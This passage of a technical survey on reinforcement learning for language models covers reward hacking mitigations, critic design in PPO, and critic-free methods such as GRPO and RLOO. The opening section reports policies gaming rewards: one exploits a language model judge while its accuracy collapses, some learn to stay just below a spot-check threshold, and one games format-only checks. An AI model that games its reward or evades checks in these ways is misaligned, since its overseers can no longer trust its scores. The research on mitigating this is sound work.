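The KL penalty also limits how much a policy can learn, and some developers now leave it out when a program checks the answers. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) propose penalizing large policy gradients instead. They argue that undeserved rewards often form sharp peaks, where a small change in the response causes a large change in its score, and that penalizing the gradient steers training toward flatter regions. The gradient penalty outperformed a KL penalty in their tests with reward models, rule-based rewards and language model judges. Their theory assumes continuous actions instead of tokens, and it doesn't cover a reward model that is wrong over a broad, flat region, such as one that gives all long answers high scores.

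Fresh human comparisons address the cause directly, because they train the reward model on what the policy now writes. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. If $k$ rounds of new labels each cover an equal part of the distance, and the constants stay the same, the final gold score rises by $\beta d \log k$. In the earlier example with $\beta = 0.4$, four rounds would add about 2.5 points to a peak gain of 1.8. They did not test this estimate, and they expected it to fail for large $k$. According to Wang and colleagues, later work found that repeated rounds reduce overoptimization, with diminishing gains.

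Spot checks during training are a less demanding version of the same idea. Wang and colleagues replaced the learned reward with the gold score for a random sample of responses, and subtracted a penalty if the learned reward had been much too high. They kept the expected penalty constant, so checking ten times as often meant penalties a tenth as large. Raising the rate from 2% to 20% of responses increased a judge's preference for the model by about 4 percentage points, while rare checks with severe penalties were barely better than no checks. At 20%, a run as long as their main ones would need about 61,000 checks, which would be a lot of work for people. Checking only suspicious responses was no more efficient, and policies showed early signs of learning to stay just below the threshold for a check.

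Reward model ensembles score each response with several models, because a response that one model overrates may not be overrated by the others. This helps only to the extent that the models' errors differ. If five models have equally noisy, independent errors, averaging their scores cuts the error variance by 80%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging cuts the variance by 40%, and adding more models can never cut it by more than half. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that ensembles are more robust to optimization when their members were pretrained separately than when they differ only in fine-tuning. Separate pretraining is expensive, and models trained on the same comparisons can still learn the same labeler mistakes.

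Rubrics are written criteria that a language model judge applies to each response. They make the intended standard explicit, but the judge can still misapply it. In one test by Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, a 0.5-billion-parameter policy learned to exploit a 1.5-billion-parameter judge on grade-school mathematics, even though the judge had the correct answers. The judge's scores rose while true accuracy collapsed. A stronger judge would probably be harder to fool, but checking responses against known answers is about as easy as grading can be.

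Using a program to compute the reward removes the reward model's errors, but any remaining errors depend on what the program checks. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to answer questions about charts. When the program checked only the format of the response, the reward rose 4.7-fold while accuracy rose 1.1-fold. When it checked the answer, accuracy improved more than four times as much for each unit of reward gained.

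Wang and colleagues found a similar difference between learned and checkable rewards in successive versions of three openly documented models, Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. The share of responses with heavy formatting, which the Qwen reward model had over-rewarded most, rose by 15 to 24 percentage points when developers trained the models on preferences. It then stayed flat during the final stage, which used checkable rewards, so that stage didn't undo the increase. Checkable rewards are also unavailable for much of what RLHF is meant to teach, such as tone or tact.

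## Why do critics fail on long responses, and what repairs them?

Ordinary PPO can fail badly when a model has to write thousands of tokens of reasoning. Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 32B on competition mathematics and used a program to check the final answers, so the policy had no learned reward to exploit. The model's responses soon became much shorter, and it scored 5.6% on AIME problems. The same model reached 41.9% when they trained the critic in advance and changed how PPO used λ.

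### A critic that underrates unfinished answers

Developers often start the critic as a copy of a reward model, even when a program supplies the reward. Yuan and colleagues found that such a critic gives low values to early prefixes and higher values as the response fills out, probably because the reward model was trained on finished responses and scores incomplete ones low. The rising values inflate the advantages of early tokens, and Yuan and colleagues blame this inflation for the shorter responses.

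A token's position can't be the whole explanation, because an error shared by every possible next token cancels on average. Bootstrapping supplies the missing step. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Li2SAO*, derive how a critic's errors enter the advantage. If $e(s)$ is the critic's error at a prefix and $D$ tokens remain, counting the current one, the error in the advantage is

$$-e(s_t) + (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{D-1} \lambda^{k-1} e(s_{t+k}).$$

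When a token ends the response, the sum is empty and only $-e(s_t)$ remains. If the token instead continues a long response, the sum is close to a weighted average of the errors over the next stretch of text. This average nearly cancels $-e(s_t)$ if the critic is too low by the same amount throughout that stretch. The critic's error therefore makes ending the response look better than it should, but has little effect on how continuing looks.

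Suppose a policy partway through a problem would succeed 60% of the time if it kept reasoning and 20% if it stopped and guessed. It rarely stops, so the true value is about 0.6, but the critic predicts only 0.05 here and for the next few hundred tokens. At λ = 0.95, stopping gets an average advantage of 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15, and continuing gets about 0. PPO therefore makes stopping more likely, although stopping cuts the chance of success by two-thirds. At λ = 1, continuing would get 0.55 and stopping 0.15, so continuing would have the higher advantage even with the same critic.

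The repair is to train the critic before the policy starts to change. Yuan and colleagues freeze the policy, keep sampling responses from it, and train the critic to predict each response's final reward. They call this value pretraining. The critic's error fell quickly at first, then more slowly. They interpret the fast stage as learning the scale of the rewards and the slow stage as learning which tokens make success more likely. With a pretrained critic, response length no longer collapsed.

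The policy's AIME score after 100 steps of PPO varied with how long the critic had been pretrained. It was 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1% with 100, and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the longest pretraining caused overfitting. But scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on Codeforces programming problems hardly changed between 100 and 150 steps of pretraining, so the drop on AIME may be partly chance.

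### When the final reward fades

Pretraining corrects the critic's initialization, but the critic keeps learning during PPO, and its targets can make its predictions inaccurate again. At λ = 0.95, the final reward has almost no weight in the targets for tokens more than about 100 steps from the end, so over most of a long response the critic learns to match its own later predictions.

Yuan and colleagues therefore use two values of λ, which they call decoupled GAE. The critic's targets use λ = 1, so every prefix gets the actual final reward as its target. The policy's advantages use a lower λ to reduce noise. Their full method, Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), combines this with value pretraining. They kept λ at 1 for the critic and varied it for the policy:

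| λ for the policy | AIME | GPQA | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3 | 48.1 | 11.7 |
| 0.95 | 41.3 | 48.7 | 12.8 |
| 0.99 | 41.9 | 48.3 | 11.4 |
| 1 | 29.4 | 46.9 | 8.4 |

Some bootstrapping helped the policy, even though it can introduce bias. Yuan and colleagues infer that noise harms the critic less than it harms the policy, because the critic only fits an average.

A test without decoupled GAE scored 29.4% on AIME. Its AIME and GPQA scores match those in the last row of the table, so it probably used λ = 1 for both networks. The drop in score therefore reflects removing bootstrapping from the policy's advantages, not training the critic on bootstrapped targets. No reported run omits only value pretraining.

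*VAPO*, from the same company, ByteDance, fills both gaps. It keeps value pretraining and decoupled GAE and adds a λ that depends on the length of the response. Over a long response, GAE's weights on the residuals sum to about $1/(1-\lambda)$. That sum is roughly the number of tokens GAE looks ahead, which is 20 at λ = 0.95 however long the response is. *VAPO* makes it proportional to the length $L$:

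$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda} = \alpha L, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}.$$

At the first token, the final reward has a weight of $\lambda^{L-1}$. For a small number $x$, $\log(1-x)$ is close to $-x$, so for a long response

$$\log \lambda^{L-1} = (L-1)\log\Big(1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}\Big) \approx -\frac{L-1}{\alpha L} \approx -\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

The weight is therefore about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ for any long response and, by the same argument, about $e^{-1/(2\alpha)}$ halfway through. The constant $\alpha$ determines these weights, and published values differ greatly. *VAPO* uses 0.05, Qi and colleagues use 0.4 in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, and Hou and colleagues use 1.5.

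| α | λ for 1,000 tokens | λ for 10,000 tokens | Reward's weight at the first token | Reward's weight halfway through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.998 | 0.000000002 | 0.00005 |
| 0.4 | 0.9975 | 0.99975 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| 1.5 | 0.9993 | 0.99993 | 0.51 | 0.72 |

With *VAPO*'s setting, the weight at the first token is constant but practically zero. The formula helps in another way, because GAE's lookahead now spans 5% of the response, or 500 tokens in a response of 10,000. This gives a mistake much more time to show up in the critic's predictions. But the training signal for early tokens still comes almost entirely from those predictions, so the method needs a good critic.

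Setting λ by response length also has a theoretical drawback. With a perfect critic, a fixed λ below 1 adds no bias, because the later residuals average to zero. Bai and colleagues point out that this argument doesn't automatically hold if λ depends on the length, which is unknown until the response ends. For example, if responses that take a wrong turn also tend to run longer, their later negative residuals get a larger weight than the positive residuals in shorter responses. Nobody has shown how much this matters in practice.

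*VAPO* makes seven changes to PPO. It removes each change in turn from the full method and reports accuracy on AIME 2024, again with Qwen2.5 32B. Ordinary PPO scored 5%.

| Change removed | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Value pretraining | 11 |
| Separate λ for the critic | 33 |
| Length-adaptive λ | 45 |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 46 |
| Equal weight for every token in the batch | 53 |
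| Extra training on correct answers | 54 |
| Several responses to each prompt | 55 |

The three largest drops come from changes to the critic or to how PPO uses its predictions. Without value pretraining, the policy collapsed much as it did under ordinary PPO. Three runs of the full method peaked at 60 to 61, so even the smaller drops exceed the variation between those runs.

The drops add up to 123 points, but the whole improvement over ordinary PPO was only 55, so the changes depend on one another. For instance, if a bad critic makes the policy stop reasoning early in training, the other six changes have little left to improve. The table shows which changes this method needs, but the drops are not separate contributions that another method could add to its own score.

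### A critic that recognizes the problem but not the mistake

A critic trained on actual rewards can still be poor at identifying which step was wrong. *VinePPO* (2024) tested this on mathematics problems by comparing the critic's value for a prefix with the share of 256 sampled continuations that succeeded. It treated that share, which has a typical error of at most about 0.03, as the prefix's true value.

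When there were five possible next steps, the critic picked the best one only slightly more often than chance (20%). Its errors were also larger later in the response, even though the outcome usually becomes easier to predict as more of the answer is written.

Yet the critic's explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9. Explained variance is the share of variation in the critic's targets that its predictions account for, and developers commonly use it to judge critics. Even a perfect critic would score below 1 when the outcome is unpredictable, so these values look good.

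A critic can get a high explained variance just by distinguishing easy prompts from hard ones. Suppose a policy solves half of its problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. The critic predicts 0.95 throughout every response to an easy problem and 0.05 throughout every response to a hard one. The final rewards have a variance of 0.25, and the critic's errors have a variance of 0.0475, so explained variance is 0.81. But the critic predicts the same value after every possible next step, so it can't rank them.

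This kind of critic still works as a baseline for the prompt, but bootstrapping from it can't locate a mistake.

*VinePPO* replaces the critic with extra rollouts. At the start of each reasoning step, the policy writes nine new continuations, and their average reward estimates the value. The change in this estimate across a step becomes the advantage of the tokens in that step. The method works because a language model can resume from any prefix of its own text.

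These estimates are noisy, with a typical error of up to 0.17, but they are right on average, so they don't systematically favor confident wording or long answers as a trained critic might. *VinePPO* outperformed PPO and reached PPO's best accuracy in as little as a third of the time, although each training step took longer.

Its benefit is harder to keep on long responses because they need more continuations, and each one is longer. A 500-token solution with ten steps needs 90 continuations averaging about 250 tokens, or about 22,500 extra tokens. A 10,000-token response with 200 steps needs 1,800 continuations averaging about 5,000 tokens, or about 9 million extra tokens. For agents, each continuation would also need a copy of the files and running programs as they were at the step where it begins.

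*SSVPO*, a method from 2026, also assigns credit to whole reasoning steps. It reorders steps to form alternative chains of reasoning and measures how much each step contributes. It can then remove steps that contribute nothing. On seven benchmarks, it outperformed *VinePPO* and several methods that give every token in a response the same credit, improving accuracy by up to 11.6%. Both results suggest that step-level credit is useful when the estimates are good, so PPO's weak results on mathematics don't show that such credit is unimportant.

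### Testing the critic's design one change at a time

Qi and colleagues, in contrast, keep the critic and look for faults in how developers usually build and train it. They reuse the test from their comparison of DPPO with PPO's clipping, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model trains on 1,460 mathematics problems it can already solve. A sound training method should bring the model's success rate close to 100%. If it doesn't, the method is at fault, because the model is capable enough and gets plenty of reward.

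Each run lasted 1,500 iterations, each with 1,024 responses from the policy and four training updates. Accuracy on AIME 2025 showed whether the improvement carried over to new problems.

DPPO was stable at λ = 1 but not at λ = 0.99, so Qi and colleagues used DPPO with λ = 0.99 as a stress test for the critic. They changed one part of the training at a time and kept each change for the next test.

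The first change limited the critic's predictions. A critic can usually output any real number, even when the reward can only be 0 or 1. In this test, many of its predictions fell below 0 or above 1. If the critic predicts 1.4 just before the last token of a correct answer, the residual is 1 − 1.4 = −0.4, so PPO discourages that token even though the answer earned the highest possible reward.

Qi and colleagues pass the critic's raw output $z$ through a function that keeps the prediction between the lowest and highest possible rewards:

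$$V = R_{\min} + (R_{\max} - R_{\min})\Big(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan z\Big).$$

For rewards of 0 and 1, a raw output of 0 gives a prediction of 0.5, 1 gives 0.75, and 10 gives 0.97. With this limit, training became stable and the success rate approached 100%.

The method requires a known reward range, which is easy to specify when a program marks answers right or wrong. It is harder to specify in classic RLHF, where a reward model's scores have no fixed limits and the KL penalty changes the total reward.

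### Why explained variance can be misleading

The second change was to train the critic on the actual final reward, as in VC-PPO. Before this change, the critic's explained variance quickly approached 1 while policy training remained unstable, because the critic's targets came partly from its own earlier predictions.

An extreme example shows how misleading this can be. A policy solves one problem 10% of the time and another 90% of the time, but the critic predicts 0.9 throughout every response to the first problem and 0.1 throughout every response to the second. All the responses have 10,000 tokens, and λ is 0.99.

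The reward affects the critic's targets only in the last few hundred tokens of each response, so over most of the response the target is almost identical to the critic's own prediction. The critic's explained variance is about 0.98 when measured against these targets but about −1.9 when measured against the actual rewards, which is far worse than always predicting the average.

When Qi and colleagues switched the critic's targets to the final reward, the policy learned faster and more steadily. Explained variance fell to a more plausible level because it now measured how well the critic predicted real outcomes. This change removes one source of false confidence in the critic, but a critic can still score well by recognizing only the prompt's difficulty, as in the earlier example. Testing whether it can rank different continuations of the same prefix would be more informative.

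### When normalization amplifies noise

Normalizing advantages across a batch keeps the size of updates steady, which is undesirable once the policy has almost nothing left to learn.

Suppose the policy solves nearly every training problem and the critic correctly expects this. Most advantages are then close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Normalization divides by that number, which makes every difference 100 times larger, including differences that come only from small errors in the critic. Normalization also subtracts the average, which can reverse a token's sign. If the average advantage is 0.01, a token with an advantage of 0.005 becomes −0.5, so PPO strongly discourages it instead of slightly encouraging it.

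In the small test, normalized advantages grew as the policy improved. Removing normalization left the training reward about the same but improved accuracy on AIME 2025. Qi and colleagues attribute the accuracy gain to gentler updates after the policy had nearly fitted the training problems.

However, without normalization, critic errors that affect all tokens equally no longer cancel. Training the critic on actual rewards and limiting its predictions should reduce these errors and make normalization less necessary.

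The last change was length-adaptive λ. A fixed λ of 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but accuracy on AIME 2025 fell after an early peak. Setting λ to 1 avoided the fall but slowed training. Length-adaptive λ with α = 0.4 gave faster training than λ = 1 and a smaller decline in accuracy than λ = 0.99. Qi and colleagues combine these changes with DPPO and call the result Best Practice Critic Optimization (BPCO).

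### Do the repairs work in larger runs?

A test on 1,460 solvable problems is good at revealing unstable training, but a method that trains stably on them might still learn poorly from new and harder problems. Qi and colleagues therefore compared BPCO with two other methods on larger tasks. One had no critic and sampled 16 responses to each prompt. The other already used decoupled GAE and length-adaptive λ, but it left the critic's predictions unlimited and normalized the advantages. All three used DPPO and the same total number of responses, so the differences in their results came from how they estimated advantages.

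They first trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 40,300 mathematics problems, with responses of up to 24,000 tokens. BPCO did better than both alternatives in training and on AIME 2025. Its critic also had a higher explained variance than the other critic, this time calculated from actual rewards.

A further test started from a version of BPCO whose critic also received the reference answer. Removing the limit on the critic's predictions slowed learning and lowered accuracy on AIME 2025. Restoring normalization did only slight harm. Qi and colleagues suggest this is because normalization should cause the most trouble when a policy fits its training data, and this policy was still some way from doing so.

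They then trained two 30-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, allowing up to 12,000 tokens per response. With one version, the older critic method made no progress on AIME 2025 after the first 100 steps. BPCO did much better than the older method with both versions, and it outperformed the critic-free method with one and matched it with the other.

In the final experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model was trained on open-ended prompts, and a language model judge scored its responses against written criteria. Reward rose faster with BPCO than with the critic-free method, though the critic-free method eventually reached a similar reward. This suggests that the changes are useful outside mathematics, although the judge's scores were used both to train the model and to measure its success.

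The larger runs are good evidence that ordinary training leaves avoidable faults in the critic. They are weaker evidence about efficiency, because a comparison at equal numbers of responses doesn't include the computation and memory that the critic needs.

### Does the critic need to train first?

The studies disagree most about how much the critic should learn before the policy starts training. In *VAPO*, omitting value pretraining lowered the score by 49 points. Hou and colleagues call large-scale critic pretraining essential for single-rollout training of agents, but they don't report a comparison with and without it. Qi and colleagues saw no benefit from critic warm-up in a small test, but they still trained the critic alone for the first 15 iterations of their larger runs.

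Bai and colleagues come closest to testing Hou and colleagues' position. The pretrained critic was not public, so they built a lighter version of the method called LiSAO. Its critic starts as a copy of the policy and trains alone for only ten steps. They trained 4-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems, some with a Python interpreter and some without tools.

When the policy began to change at step 10, the critic's explained variance was about −3 without tools and −5 with them. It reached zero, the score for always predicting the average, at about step 30 without tools and step 36 with them. LiSAO also learned more slowly than GRPO at first. Averaged over three years of AIME, it trailed by 9.9 points without tools and 6.0 with them at step 100. By step 500, it trailed by 1.7 points without tools and led by 1.4 with them.

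Bai and colleagues blame the untrained critic for the slow start. The timing supports this for tool use, where LiSAO fell behind immediately. But without tools, LiSAO kept up with GRPO until about step 50 and fell behind only after the critic's explained variance had become positive. Negative explained variance therefore can't account for that gap, though the critic may still have been poor at judging individual steps.

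Their remedy, Li²SAO, trains the policy without the critic until the critic is ready. The policy writes eight responses to each prompt, and each response's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the others', as in GRPO. Meanwhile, the critic learns to predict each response's reward minus the average for that prompt, so it can't reduce its error just by recognizing how hard the prompt is.

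The critic's training also leaves out the opening tokens that successful and failed responses to a prompt share, because the critic can't predict from identical text which response will succeed. An additional loss pushes the critic's last prediction for a successful response at least 0.1 above its last prediction for a failed one.

Training switches to the ordinary critic-based method once the critic explains more than 20% of the variation in these relative outcomes and ranks the successful response above the failed one in more than 65% of pairs. It must meet both thresholds for ten steps in a row, after at least 60 steps of training. Both checks use the prediction just before the last token, when the answer has usually been written, so a critic could pass without being good at judging unfinished reasoning. In the experiments, training switched at step 142 without tools and step 137 with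 them.

| Method | No tools, step 100 | No tools, step 500 | Tools, step 100 | Tools, step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.1 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 61.8 |
| LiSAO | 25.2 | 61.9 | 45.4 | 63.2 |
| Li²SAO | 42.5 | 67.0 | 52.2 | 64.6 |

Li²SAO removed the slow start and finished ahead of both alternatives. But at step 100 it hadn't started using the critic's predictions, so its 7.4-point lead over GRPO without tools can't have come from the critic. The two methods limit policy updates differently, which might explain part of that lead, and chance might explain the rest.

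Another of their comparisons suggests that chance matters. A variant that trained the critic on ordinary rewards scored 29.4% on AIME 2025 at step 100 without tools, compared with 39.0% for the full method. Unless the variant switched unusually early, its policy had been learning from the same kind of advantages as the full method's policy. If chance can produce differences of almost ten points, the final leads of about 3 points over GRPO are weak evidence.

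The disagreement about warm-up is easier to understand alongside the settings:

| Study | Policy size, in billions of parameters | λ or α for the policy | Critic training before the policy changes | Evidence on its effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 32 | λ = 0.95 or 0.99 | 100 steps | Better than 50 or 150 steps on AIME |
| *VAPO* | 32 | α = 0.05 | 50 steps | 60% on AIME 2024, against 11% without it |
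| Qi and colleagues, small test | 1.5 | λ = 1 or 0.99, or α = 0.4 | None | No benefit seen from adding it |
| Hou and colleagues | 30 | α = 1.5 | Large-scale pretraining, then 10 steps | No direct comparison |
| Bai and colleagues, LiSAO | 4 | α = 1.5 | 10 steps | Slow start, mostly made up by step 500 |

The results likely differ partly because the critics start from different models. *VAPO*'s critic starts from a reward model, whose low scores for unfinished text can systematically encourage the policy to stop early. Once the policy writes only short answers, the critic has no long ones to learn from, so training may never recover. LiSAO's critic starts from the policy and makes large errors, but its training recovered.

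The amount of bootstrapping also matters. With *VAPO*'s setting, the policy updates for early tokens depend almost entirely on the critic's predictions, so little corrects the policy if those predictions are wrong. In the small BPCO test, the final reward influenced these updates much more when λ was 1 or α was 0.4.

The critic in that test also had unusually good conditions for catching up. The policy wrote about 1,050 responses to each problem during the run, and the critic's learning rate was ten times the policy's, compared with only twice the policy's in VC-PPO and *VAPO*. A slow start would also be hard to notice after 1,500 iterations on problems the model could already solve.

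These differences suggest that warm-up matters most when the critic starts from a reward model and the policy relies heavily on bootstrapping. No study has yet varied the warm-up, the starting model and λ separately, so it isn't clear which of them accounts for most of the 49 points in *VAPO*. For a new training run, a short warm-up is a precaution that takes little compute, because the policy doesn't need to train during it. It also lets the developer check the critic against real outcomes before relying on it.

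## Can the critic be left out?

Developers can leave the critic out, and DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known model trained without one. The usual replacement is the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. This removes a large network and its errors from training, but it requires more responses per prompt and gives every token in a response the same credit.

### The case against the critic

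*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from DeepSeek, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the most widely used critic-free method. According to the paper, GRPO drops the critic because it takes memory and computation and is hard to make accurate at every token when only the end of a response gets a score.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) adds that long reasoning makes prediction even harder, because a model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because a critic only has to predict the average reward from each point. An uncertain outcome doesn't make that prediction wrong, but it does make the critic's targets noisier, so the critic needs more data to learn from them.

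In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) also object that PPO can need four models in memory and considerable expertise to tune. Their more ambitious claim is that language models have little need for PPO's noise reduction. A pretrained and fine-tuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, whereas a robot often starts with random weights, so its early behavior is close to arbitrary and its rewards vary a lot. Because the only real reward comes at the end of a response, they treat the whole response as a single action. In their view, reducing noise is not worth biasing the gradients.

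This argument applies more to bootstrapping than to the critic itself, because at λ = 1 the critic is only a baseline and adds no bias.

### What *Back to Basics* found

Ahmadian and colleagues tested these claims on two 7-billion-parameter models, Pythia and Llama, using Reddit summaries and an Anthropic dataset of conversations. They first varied λ in PPO. The reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell steadily as λ was lowered to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it slightly improved the reward.

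They then compared whole methods. GPT-4 judged each model's responses against reference responses, and the table gives the percentage of comparisons the model won.

| Method | Critic? | Summaries, Pythia | Conversations, Pythia | Conversations, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Policy gradient with a learned baseline | Yes | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE with a running-average baseline | No | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
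| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | No | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | No | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| DPO | No | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RLOO with four responses beat PPO by 10 to 32 points, but much of that gap can be closed without removing the critic. The method in the second row still learns a baseline but has no bootstrapping or clipping, and on the Llama model it gained 20 of the 32 points. Replacing its learned baseline with a running average added at most 3 more. The rest came with sampling several responses to each prompt.

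PPO also seems to have gone badly wrong on the Llama model. The PPO-trained model's replies averaged 17 tokens, compared with 61 for RLOO with four responses. This resembles the collapse in length that Yuan and colleagues later traced to a badly initialized critic.

These results are therefore stronger evidence against PPO's usual settings than against critics. They also come from experiments with short responses and a learned reward, so they are weak evidence about reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens.

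### Averages in place of predictions

RLOO stands for REINFORCE Leave-One-Out. The policy writes $k$ responses to a prompt, and the baseline for each one is the average reward of the others:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j.$$

Leaving out the response's own reward keeps the baseline independent of that response, as the baseline proof requires.

GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group, $\bar R$, and divides by the group's standard deviation:

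$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\mathrm{std}(R)}.$$

Here the baseline includes the response's own reward, which seems to break the proof's condition. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that this is harmless, because

$$R_i - \bar R = \frac{k-1}{k}\, A_i^{\text{RLOO}}.$$

Using the full average shrinks every advantage by the same factor, which a higher learning rate can offset. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales the advantages by a different factor for each prompt, so no single learning rate can undo it.

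*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes that division and calls the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". The advantage is then $R_i - \bar R$.

Suppose four responses to a prompt earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other three responses from each response's reward. That average is 1/3 for each success and 2/3 for each failure, so the advantages are 2/3, −2/3, −2/3 and 2/3. The average and standard deviation of all four rewards are both 0.5, so the advantages are 1, −1, −1 and 1 in GRPO and 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5 in Dr. GRPO.

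Within this group, the methods differ only in scale. A second group, with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, shows how they weight prompts differently. The last row shows a version of REINFORCE++, explained below, for a batch of only these two groups.

| Method | Success in 1, 0, 0, 1 | Failure in 1, 0, 0, 1 | Success in 1, 0, 0, 0 | Failure in 1, 0, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 0.67 | −0.67 | 1.00 | −0.33 |
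| GRPO | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| REINFORCE++ with a group baseline | 1.07 | −1.07 | 1.60 | −0.53 |

With an outcome reward, GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. If a successful response contains a wrong step that the model later corrects, GRPO reinforces the wrong step as strongly as the correction.

If all four responses succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. (GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is also zero here, so implementations add a small constant to it.) The group takes as much computation to generate as any other, but the policy learns nothing from its rewards.

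If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, all $k$ responses in a group get the same reward with probability $p^k + (1-p)^k$. With eight responses, that is 0.8% for a prompt solved half the time and 66% for one solved 5% of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to recorded solve rates for 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset and found that 44% of groups of eight would have equal rewards.

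### Is dividing by the standard deviation a mistake?

Liu and colleagues call the effect of dividing by the standard deviation a difficulty bias, because it gives extra weight to prompts that are very easy or very hard. If seven of eight responses succeed, the standard deviation is 0.33, so the one failure gets an advantage of −2.65 and each success gets 0.38. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, concludes that GRPO learns most from prompts where nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail, and very little from evenly split ones.

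That conclusion goes too far. For 0-or-1 rewards, Bay and Yearick prove that a group's GRPO update, before any clipping, is

$$\mathrm{std}(R)\,\big(\bar g_{+} - \bar g_{-}\big),$$

where $\bar g_+$ and $\bar g_-$ are the average gradients of the log-probability for the successful and failed responses. Dr. GRPO multiplies the same difference by the square of the standard deviation. Both factors are largest for an even split. The factor for a group with seven successes is 66% of the even split's factor under GRPO and 44% under Dr. GRPO. The division narrows the gap between lopsided and even groups without reversing it.

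Whether this bias is bad depends on the goal, and a developer who cares most about hard problems might want it. With large groups, Dr. GRPO maximizes the average success rate, while GRPO maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is a prompt's success rate. Under GRPO, a small improvement on a prompt solved 5% of the time therefore counts 2.3 times as much as the same improvement on one solved half the time. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, which reduced each prompt to a single success probability, GRPO improved on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled.

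GRPO also divides each response's loss by the number of tokens in the response. This is harder to defend, because the policy can reduce the penalty on each token of a wrong answer by writing more. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 puts a weight of −0.01 on each token if it has 100 tokens, but only −0.001 if it has 1,000. Dr. GRPO divides by the same constant for every response instead.

Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. GRPO's responses kept getting longer even after the reward's growth had slowed. Dr. GRPO reached similar accuracy, and its wrong answers were much shorter. Some of the growth in length that people took for better reasoning was therefore probably a side effect of GRPO's formula. Using a critic doesn't prevent this, since they found the same division by response length in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined.

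### What GRPO keeps from PPO

GRPO keeps PPO's old policy, probability ratios and clipping. Its objective is

$$L^{\text{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t \Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{i,t}\Big)\Big].$$

Besides replacing the critic, GRPO moves the KL penalty out of the reward and into the loss. For each token it estimates the divergence as

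$$D = u - \log u - 1, \qquad u = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

which is never negative. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the reference policy gives it 0.6, $D$ is 0.31, while the log-ratio in PPO's penalty is −0.69. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that PPO's version adds up over the response and may discourage long answers.

Clipping had little effect in some of DeepSeek's training. *DeepSeekMath* made one update per batch, so every ratio was 1. One stage of DeepSeek-R1's training set ε to 10, which let a ratio rise to 11 before clipping removed the gradient.

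### Normalizing over the whole batch

GRPO's division by the standard deviation causes a different problem when the reward comes from a reward model. Suppose four responses score 2.00, 2.01, 2.01 and 2.00, and the differences are noise. GRPO gives them advantages of −1, 1, 1 and −1, the same as if two answers were right and two were wrong. RLOO's advantages would be about ±0.007.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, propose using the mean and standard deviation of the whole batch:

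$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}_{\text{batch}}(R)}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{batch}}(R)}.$$

This works with a single response per prompt. (The full version also subtracts the KL penalties from each token onward before normalizing.) For reasoning tasks and agents, a second version subtracts the group's average and then divides by the standard deviation of the batch. A noisy group like the one above then has little influence, because its small differences stay small relative to those in the rest of the batch.

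With an 8-billion-parameter chat model, the one-response version scored 46.7 on a benchmark of difficult prompts. GRPO scored 46.8 and RLOO 44.6, each with four responses per prompt. When a 7-billion-parameter model solved math problems with Python, the version with a group baseline averaged 24.1%, compared with 22.6% for GRPO and 21.9% for PPO. That version's KL penalty also differed from GRPO's, so the normalization may not account for the whole difference.

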